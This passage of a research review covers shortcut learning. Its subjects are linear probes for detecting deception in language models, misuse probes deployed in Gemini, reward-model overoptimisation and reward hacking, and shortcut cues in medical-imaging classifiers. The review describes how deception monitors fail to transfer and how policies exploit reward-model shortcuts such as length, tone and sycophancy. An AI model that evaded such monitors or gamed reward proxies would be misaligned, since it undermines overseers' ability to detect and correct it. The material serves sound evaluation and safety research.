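Researchers draw different conclusions from a probe's failure to transfer. Kumar infers that no universal probe is possible. Ying and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that a general direction may exist even though training on one domain didn't find it. They cite their jointly trained probe and their finding that some directions work across all their domains while others work in only one.

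Their logical point is sound, because many directions can separate true from false examples in a single domain, just as location and shape both separate the training pictures of stars and moons. Training returns only one of these directions. If it fails in another domain, that direction isn't general, but one of the others might still be. For example, in Yoo and Skapars's search, probes fitted only to role-play transferred well once the search had removed most components.

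Comparing a transferred probe with one trained on the target domain helps to distinguish the possible explanations.

| Transferred probe | Probe trained on the target | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The activations at this layer lack a usable linear signal |
| Near 0.5 | High | The signal exists, but the transferred probe uses a different direction |
| Far below 0.5 | High | The transferred probe uses a cue that has reversed |
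| High | High | The domains share either the target property or a cue |

Poulis and colleagues give examples of the first two rows. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Two-city statements require only two separate facts, so the model can judge them without counting. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on such sums scored only 0.59 when the model was asked whether the sum was correct. Training on a different domain would not help much there, unless the signal is in another layer or is non-linear.

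Poulis and colleagues also show that a claim about a general truth direction has to specify the layer. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler argued in 2024 that models represent truth in two dimensions, with one general direction and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that this describes layer 12, which the earlier work had studied. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction was dominant. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the directions of the probes and improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts.

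Kumar's other argument against a single direction is weaker. Probes that used only the first principal component scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while probes that used 50 components were almost perfect. But a linear probe scores cases along a single direction, however many components it combines. The result shows that the direction of greatest variance is a poor detector, but some other single direction could still be a good one.

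The positive evidence also has gaps. Joint training gives a probe labelled examples from every domain in its test, so the probe could combine several narrow cues into one set of weights. A stronger test would leave each domain out of training in turn. Ying and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along the directions they had found. Most narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for right answers, while the general one slightly reduced it, so the model may not use the general direction even if it is present.

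Part of the dispute is about what counts as a lie. When a prompt asks for falsehoods and the model says something true, Ying and colleagues call the statement a lie because it violates the user's expectation, while von Klinski and colleagues call it honest because it agrees with the default assistant's belief. A probe that perfectly matches one definition will therefore misclassify these cases under the other. Researchers looking for a general direction first have to decide which property it should track.

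Probes have often failed to transfer because of how researchers trained them, and several studies have recovered the signal that the failed probes missed. None has shown a direction that works on every kind of deception, and a developer who needs a monitor can't assume that one exists.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend training separate probes for specific threats. A single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to kinds of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they chose the best match after seeing the results. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that a similar gain is possible when the kind of deception is known in advance, but a monitor may have to detect kinds that nobody anticipated.

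### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect one kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations that Gemini already produces, so they need far less compute than a second language model would need to read each prompt. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

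Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. The poor performance arises partly because a standard linear probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. In an invented example, each of ten harmful tokens scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 misses the harmful passage in the longer prompt.

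Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token, or the highest average over a short stretch of text, instead of the average over the whole prompt. In the example, the highest score is 5 at either length. These probes performed better on long prompts. But a long harmless prompt also has more tokens that might score high by chance, so the tests have to include ordinary long prompts as well as attacks. To generalise broadly, the probes also needed varied training data, including conversations with several turns.

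Varied data is hard to get when the behaviour of interest is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty with as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples helped. In the spam task, doubling the positives with examples written by a language model worked about as well as doubling the number of real ones, but increasing them ten- or twentyfold this way made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to fit the style of the generated text, which would be another shortcut.

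Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. The probe's classification stands when its score is very low or very high, and prompts with scores in between go to the language model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. This arrangement works well for prompts with intermediate scores but offers less protection against a reversed cue, which can produce an extreme score in the wrong direction, so that the prompt never reaches the language model. To find such errors, a developer would also have to send the language model a random sample of the prompts with extreme scores.

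## Reward models under optimisation

A classifier or probe normally has no influence on the inputs it receives, but a reward model does. Developers train it on pairs of answers to give higher scores to the ones people preferred. They then train another model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. This training favours whatever raises the score, including any shortcut the reward model has learned, and the answers being scored change as the policy changes. A classifier that uses grass to identify cows would face the same problem if someone paid photographers for every picture it labelled "cow", because some of them would start photographing camels in meadows. A validity range measured on the policy's early answers may therefore not hold for its later ones.

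### How length and tone come to stand in for quality

Reward models usually minimise the same logistic loss as in Li's two-signal model. Here the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, and any feature that widens it lowers the loss. If longer answers are preferred more often, the reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher.

Raters may prefer longer answers because those answers contain more useful information. Length is then an ordinary shortcut, and pairs in which the shorter answer is better would expose it. But raters may also like length, tidy formatting or agreement for their own sake. The labels are then biased, and more labels from the same raters won't remove the bias. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces length bias and sycophancy to such preferences. Reward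 models can also learn cues that are harder to anticipate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### Tests that change one attribute

Lu and colleagues took answers people had preferred and used a language model to write three versions of each: a longer one with the same content, a shortened version of that one, and a longer one that drifts off topic. Because the language model wrote all three, traces of rewriting can't explain differences in their scores. The table compares an ordinary reward model with theirs, CARP.

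| Reward model | Longer against shortened (50% is neutral) | On-topic against off-topic (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| CARP | 48.0% | 64.2% |

If the first column gives the share of pairs in which the longer version won, the ordinary model scored the shorter version higher in three out of four pairs, the reverse of the usual length bias. However the column is read, the model was far from neutral on length, and its scores didn't separate on-topic answers from off-topic ones. The figures come from about 100 answers, so CARP's 14-point gain on the topic test is only about two standard errors.

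CARP's training penalises an answer if a separate decoder can't reconstruct the prompt from it, so a refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, CARP raised overall accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% but lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 88.2%.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the preferred answer by fixed rules. The rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition or neutralise a confident tone, while the prompt and the rejected answer stay the same. Let m be the margin with the original answer and m_edited the margin with an edited one. The pair's sensitivity is

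s = average of |m − m_edited| + μ · (share of edited versions for which m_edited is below 0),

where μ sets the weight of the second term. Pairs with high sensitivity then count for less in training. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, another benchmark, this raised a small reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%, and accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. The ordinary model did worse than chance on the hard pairs, and the new method only brought it up to chance.

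The measure's second term counts every edited pair that the model ranks wrongly, even if the model also ranked the original pair wrongly, so it mixes reliance on surface cues with ordinary error. An edit may also remove useful content, because outside mathematics and code an edited answer needs only a 55% word overlap with the original.

When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, and used those values throughout, accuracy on hard pairs fell sharply, to 38.5%. A reward model's reliance on surface cues therefore changes during training, before any policy has optimised against it.

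Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe CausalRM, a reward model that splits its activations into two parts and computes the score from only one. Training discourages the other part from carrying information about the score. They grouped preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the average score of each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models clearly gave longer solutions lower scores. This test doesn't hold content fixed, and harder problems may need longer solutions, so length may not be the cause of the lower scores.

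Their second test is better controlled. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of each in the test data. Training on the altered data instead of the original lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2% for the ordinary reward model and from 72.3% to 70.6% for CausalRM.

If the phrase appears independently in each test answer, exactly one answer has it in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs. A model that always chose that answer, and kept its 70.6% accuracy on the remaining pairs, would score 0.42 × 50% + 0.58 × 70.6% = 62%. The ordinary model did slightly worse than this, so it probably chose the answer with the phrase in nearly every pair where only one answer had it.

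Tests of single attributes don't show how a reward model will perform when a policy optimises against it. Yang and colleagues trained policies on mathematics problems with four reward models and compared the policies' final answers with the known solutions. Before this training, the policy got 66.9% right.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs of answers | Policy's final answers right after training |
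|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM, a method for filtering out irrelevant information, was almost as accurate on pairs as the ordinary model, yet the policy trained on its scores got much worse. In the test with the added phrase, which used dialogue instead of mathematics, InfoRM had lost only 4.0 points, while the ordinary model had lost 11.4. Its robustness to one known cue therefore gave little assurance about which shortcuts the policy would find.

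### Score and quality: an illustrative derivation

A simple model shows when selecting for a score helps and when it does harm. Suppose an answer has quality Q and padding L, which are independent standard normal variables, and its score is R = Q + bL with b above 0. The variance of R is 1 + b², and its covariance with Q is 1. For normal variables, the expected value of Q given R is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of R, so

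E[Q | R = r] = r/(1 + b²).

By the same rule, expected padding is br/(1 + b²). If b is 0.5, answers that score 3 have an average quality of 2.4 and average padding of 1.2. Selecting for score still raises quality, but quality rises more slowly than the score.

Now suppose that padding also does harm, so that the true value is Q − cL. Then

E[Q − cL | R = r] = r(1 − bc)/(1 + b²).

When bc exceeds 1, the average true value falls as the score rises. If b is 0.5 and c is 3, answers that score 3 have an average true value of −1.2.

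Neither case produces a peak, because a straight line rises or falls throughout. When bc exceeds 1, the score is also negatively correlated with true value among ordinary answers, so an evaluator could find the problem before any optimisation. One way to get a peak is for the harm to grow faster than the padding, as when a little padding is harmless but a lot makes an answer unreadable. If the true value is Q − L² and b is 0.5, its expectation is

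E[Q − L² | R = r] = 0.8r − 0.16r² − 0.8,

which peaks at a score of 2.5. Only about 1.3% of unselected answers score higher than that, and over all answers the correlation between score and true value is positive. An ordinary test would therefore be reassuring.

Even if padding does no harm, expected quality can peak and then fall as the score rises. This can happen if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, but quality is not. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality, so expected quality returns towards the average.

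A rare, large error has a similar effect. Suppose the score equals quality, except that one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points. The table gives the average quality under best-of-n, where a developer samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| n | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

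The phrase usually doesn't appear in a sample of 100 answers, but it almost always appears in a sample of 3,000, where it determines which answer wins. In still larger samples, several answers contain the phrase, and quality recovers because the best of them wins.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels for pairs of answers. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. They call this overoptimisation. They also derive a general version of the first formula above and note that it can't explain the fall,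 which must come from errors with a different distribution or from some other mechanism.

They measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero when the policy's distribution of answers matches that of the starting model and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

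- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, which peaks at d = α/(2β)
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, so the shape of the curve was predictable in their set-up. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit measured for one method doesn't apply to the other.

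*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the only cause.

### Where the peak lies for current reward models

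*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies judges, language models that read two stories and say which is better. Some judges reason before answering, and others answer directly. The gold model was a larger judge trained on votes on Reddit stories.

With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the gold rating of the largest policy (8 billion parameters) peaked around training step 130. The rating of a policy half that size peaked around step 320, and those of two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. Gao and colleagues found that the ratings of policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These results need not conflict, because a larger policy may move further from its starting point in each step.

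Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than direct judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the policy trained by the direct judge reached a higher gold rating. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when its accuracy on the fixed set was 79.2% than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Many of the policies trained by direct judges peaked in the last few dozen steps, so their ratings might have risen further if the experiment had continued.

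Training policies with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet, doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on a separate set of difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Accuracy can also peak almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions was 50.0% accurate at step 15 of 476, 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, while its proxy score rose. A developer who first checked accuracy at step 50 would have missed the best version. Over the whole run, answers became 86 words longer on average and used more citations and legal jargon.

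### Whether the peak can be predicted

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, predict how high the gold score can rise from the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer should therefore let K grow in proportion to log M, because beyond that point further optimisation can't increase the guaranteed limit on the gain.

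They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). With best-of-n and n up to 8,192, the peak gold score closely followed a + b√(log M), with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest proxy a formula with log M instead of √(log M) fitted almost as well (0.990 compared with 0.992), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Under either formula, the peak score rises slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

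This result predicts the height of the peak better than its position. Aouad and colleagues fitted the highest gold score they observed at each amount of data, but the advice about K comes from the theory. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a policy in training.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a method for finding where true reward peaks. They argue that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this turning point using a sample of answers with true scores, so it cannot predict the peak for a task without such labels.

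Their theorem is also too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. In the example with the added phrase, average quality changes direction twice, and would still do so if quality were capped at a high value. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if average true reward changes direction at most once from the lowest-scoring answers to the highest. An evaluator who has found one turning point should therefore check a few larger values of n.

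A proxy can also be wrong without producing a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Selecting for this proxy does no harm, because it ranks the answers correctly even though every score is wrong. The size of the errors therefore matters less than whether optimisation selects answers with large errors.

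### When the true reward is another model

These experiments express the boundary as an amount of optimisation, in steps, KL divergence or number of samples. In most of them, however, the "true" reward is another model's score, and that model may share the proxy's shortcuts. In the derivation above, suppose the gold model also likes padding and gives the score Q + gL. Its expected score is then

E[Q + gL | R = r] = r(1 + bg)/(1 + b²).

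If b = 1, c = 2 and g = 0.5, each extra point of proxy score raises the gold score by 0.75 and lowers the true value by 0.5. A researcher tracking the gold score would see it improve steadily, with no peak.

The story-writing experiment shows signs of this problem. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's policy at its gold peak had the same opening line. They also used a different model to compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It rated the story from the direct judge's policy higher in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage measured with the gold model.

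Accuracy also fell in the legal experiment and for the mathematics policy trained with InfoRM, so overoptimisation does not occur only when a model is the standard. Researchers can check the answers in both tasks, but for advice or fiction, people have to rate new samples from the policy as it trains. Developers can also use those ratings to update the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

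## Observation of systems in use

A reward model's inputs change because the policy learns from its scores, whereas a medical classifier's inputs change with events such as the arrival of a new scanner, a move to a different hospital or an outbreak of disease. Evaluators can study these latter changes by testing the unmodified system on data from another site, period or population and checking whether a shortcut explains any loss of accuracy.

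In medical imaging, an internal test uses new scans from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an external test uses scans from elsewhere. Anyone with labelled external scans can measure the drop in performance between the two tests. Explaining the drop is harder because the hospitals can differ in several ways at once.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the classifier that identified hospitals from a metal token. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC of three models.

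| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 on patients from one hospital and 0.805 on patients from the other. The pooled test contains many pairs of a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and a patient without pneumonia from NIH, and a model can rank those correctly by recognising the hospital. For a yes-or-no cue, AUROC is the average of the share of positives that have the cue and the share of negatives that lack it. About 91% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the scans without pneumonia came from NIH, so the hospital alone should give an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861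 for a rule that ranked patients by hospital alone.

A separate network identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. The metal token made this easy, but cropping it out would not have removed the cue, because most regions of an NIH scan were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

AUROC fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 in Indiana mainly because the internal score was inflated. The model trained on both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana as the other two models. However, only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, so the margins of error are wide. An evaluator could have found the problem without external data by reporting AUROC separately for each hospital.

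To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the inflation, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but each hospital's rate varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH and Mount Sinai | Internal AUROC (pooled) | External AUROC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
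| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, but the external score, from Indiana, did not. Each external score has a margin of error of about 0.09, so their apparent decline could be due to chance. The experiment combines a natural cue with a planted correlation, which makes it much better evidence about the cause than the original comparison between hospitals.

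Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency scans from its inpatient scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used equipment from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

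### COVID-19 models and perfect confounding

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive scans from one source and negative scans from another. Any difference between the sources then matched the label perfectly, which corresponds to a training ρ of 1 in Li's two-signal model. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and tested them on scans from other hospitals. DeGrave told Physics World that they had to rebuild them because researchers published instructions for making their models instead of the trained models.

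The first dataset combined 408 positive scans, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative scans from NIH. The second used positive and negative scans from the same region of Spain. Models trained on the first dataset did well on new scans from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the second also did much worse on the first, so taking all the scans from one region had not removed the problem.

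DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed it too, so network size was not responsible. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently. Scans in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

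They then looked for the cues by mapping the image regions that most affected the output. These maps often highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative scan lowered the model's odds of COVID-19 for the positive scan by a factor of about 280 and raised them for the negative one by a factor of about a million. Very few swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The figures come from one pair of scans, so they show that the model can respond to the markers but not how often the markers determine its answer.

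External tests can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that their models used the patient's position in the frame, which differed between positive and negative scans in both datasets. A model that relies on position keeps some of its accuracy at the new hospitals without detecting the disease. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained at the new hospitals depended on such cues.

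Zech and colleagues give an example of a shortcut that external testing could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would do well at every hospital that treats the condition but fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. To find this failure, an evaluator has to test the model on untreated patients specifically.

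Both studies used stored images and models rebuilt for research, so neither measured harm to patients, and their scores don't necessarily apply to current products. The kinds of cue they examined are still relevant, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists scanner type, chest drains, side markers and rulers among the cues that earlier researchers identified.

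Evaluators can use the same design with data from different periods. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) tested a model developed with scans from 9,860 patients on 5,893 more recent patients. They also considered how the images were taken and who the patients were, which can help narrow down what has changed.

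### Separating encoding from use

A network that can identify the hospital may not use that information when it diagnoses pneumonia. The same question arises for a patient's age or race, with the added difficulty that age can be a legitimate guide to disease. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, address it by changing how strongly a model encodes the attribute. For age and effusion (fluid around the lungs), the test works as follows:

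1. Train a network to detect effusion. Then freeze it and train a linear model to predict age from its last layer of activations. The average error was 11.9 years, between the 6.4 years of a network trained to predict age and the 13.6 years from always guessing the average age.
2. Measure how the network's errors vary with age. Among patients with the same true diagnosis, fit a logistic curve to the chance that the network reports effusion at each age. The unfairness score is the average size of the slope for patients with and without effusion, and a score of 0.01 means that the odds change by about 10.5% per decade of age.
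3. Retrain the network with a second output that predicts age. Depending on the sign of a setting, training this output either strengthens the age information in the shared layers or removes it. Brown and colleagues used 25 settings and five random seeds, for 125 networks.
4. Discard networks with an AUROC below 0.8, and compute the rank correlation between age error and unfairness in the rest. A negative correlation means that networks that encode age more strongly are less fair, which Brown and colleagues take as the sign of a shortcut.

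They also resampled the training data to widen or remove the age gap between patients with and without effusion, and applied the test to a skin-disease model.

| Condition and training data | Age gap | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, wider gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced ages | About 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
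| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results show that networks can encode age about equally well but use it to different degrees. Among networks that predicted age with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, average unfairness was 0.0016 after training on balanced data and 0.0384 after training on data with the wider gap. An evaluator who only probed for age would have judged the two groups alike.

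Brown and colleagues conclude that the acne model is unfair to some age groups but that a shortcut isn't the main cause. Its training data might instead have included too few older patients with acne, or acne may look different in them. However, the correlation for acne is almost the same as the one they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. The acne correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for significance and the effusion correlation just passes it, so the test doesn't show that the two cases differ.

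The test has also been useful for race. Among versions of a model that detects an enlarged heart, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, and some of the retrained networks were fairer than the original without losing accuracy. For effusion, however, removing age information made the networks slightly fairer but less accurate overall.

The test requires retraining, so it examines a way of training a model, and a hospital that has bought a finished product can't apply it. Retraining may also remove other information that varies with age, such as signs of a second illness, and so change fairness for a different reason. The test doesn't give a validity range either. It can show that errors depend on how a network encodes age, but the evaluator needs data from a new hospital to learn how large those errors are there.

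### Accuracy on old and new data

External tests are expensive, so developers would like to predict their results from internal scores. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on data from the training source. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

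Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where the differences between good models would otherwise be tiny. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data gets 81.5% on the new data, and one with 99% gets 94.8%. Every model does worse on the new data, but the ranking stays the same.

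| Training data | New data | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
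| CIFAR-10 | Added noise with the same structure as the images | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added noise that is independent in each pixel | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, models built with old and new methods fell on the same line, as did models with more training data or longer training. These choices moved a model along the line but not above it.

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple setting. Each class is a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. In the new data, the distance between the classes shrinks by a factor α, the spread of each cloud grows by a factor γ (unrelated to Li's γ), and the centres also move in a random direction. The line then has slope α/γ, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be unrelated to the direction a model uses. When a shortcut reverses, the data change along a direction the models use, so this argument does not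 apply.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

Camelyon17 is one of the exceptions that Miller and colleagues report. Its models detect tumours in small images of lymph-node tissue, and the external test uses slides from a hospital where the staining is different. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. This underspecification is so severe that accuracy at the original hospitals is useless for choosing between the models.

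Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at the same data more closely. They retrained the last layer of ten networks, using ten random seeds for each and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the original hospitals and lowered it at the new one. When they pooled the networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, this pattern disappeared, and the plot looked like the vertical band that an earlier study had reported. They also found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

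Li's two-signal model can produce both patterns. Suppose a group of models recognise the animal equally well but differ in how often they follow the background instead. As this share rises, accuracy on the old data changes in proportion to (training ρ − γ), and accuracy on the new data in proportion to (test ρ − γ). The slope of the line through these models, on the ordinary accuracy scale, is therefore

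(test ρ − γ) / (training ρ − γ).

With Li's values of γ = 0.55 and a training ρ of 0.80, the slope is 0.6 when test ρ is 0.70, zero when it is 0.55, and −2.2 when it is 0. In the last case, each point gained on the old data comes with a loss of 2.2 points on the new data. But if the models never use the background and differ only in how well they recognise the animal, the two accuracies rise together in all three cases. So whether a plot rises or falls depends on how the chosen models differ and on the new data. This fits Teney and colleagues' argument that earlier studies missed reversals because of the models they sampled.

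One proposal is that the pattern also depends on the size of the change. Small changes give a rising line, larger ones give no clear relation or a falling line, and in extreme cases every model does badly on the new data. This ordering is informal, and "size" is hard to define in advance.

Mislabelled training data is another cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. With correct labels, models that were more accurate on old data were also more accurate on new data, even though the shortcut was available. When the researchers corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained the models until they fitted every label, models that were more accurate on old data were less accurate on new data. Among models that did not fit every wrong label, accuracy on old and new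 data still rose together, but the relation was weaker.

To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details of the image that are unrelated to the class. Relying on these details does little harm on images like those in the training set, but can add up to a wrong answer when the details all change at once. In a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, adding data with the same share of wrong labels raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one, because the model had more wrong labels to memorise. They prove that such errors become likely under conditions that include the shift pushing the score in the wrong direction and most correct answers having small margins. Labels extracted automatically from medical reports contain mistakes, so developers of imaging models have a reason to stop training before the model fits every label.

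### Predicting failure from internal scores

Where the line holds, a developer can use it to estimate a new model's accuracy at a known site. Fitting the line requires labelled cases from that site and the scores of several earlier models. A line fitted at one hospital can't be assumed to hold at another, and an average score doesn't identify the patients for whom the model fails. The models could also fit the line closely while sharing a shortcut, since they could all lose accuracy in the same way.

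One proposed method estimates accuracy at a new site without labels, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement between models often follows the same line, which a developer can fit using unlabelled data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this works almost perfectly without a spurious correlation but breaks down with one, when agreement lies above accuracy. This is probably because models that follow the same shortcut make the same mistakes. Two copies of the grass rule agree on every photograph, including the cows on sand that both get wrong. The method would therefore overestimate accuracy when models share a shortcut, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

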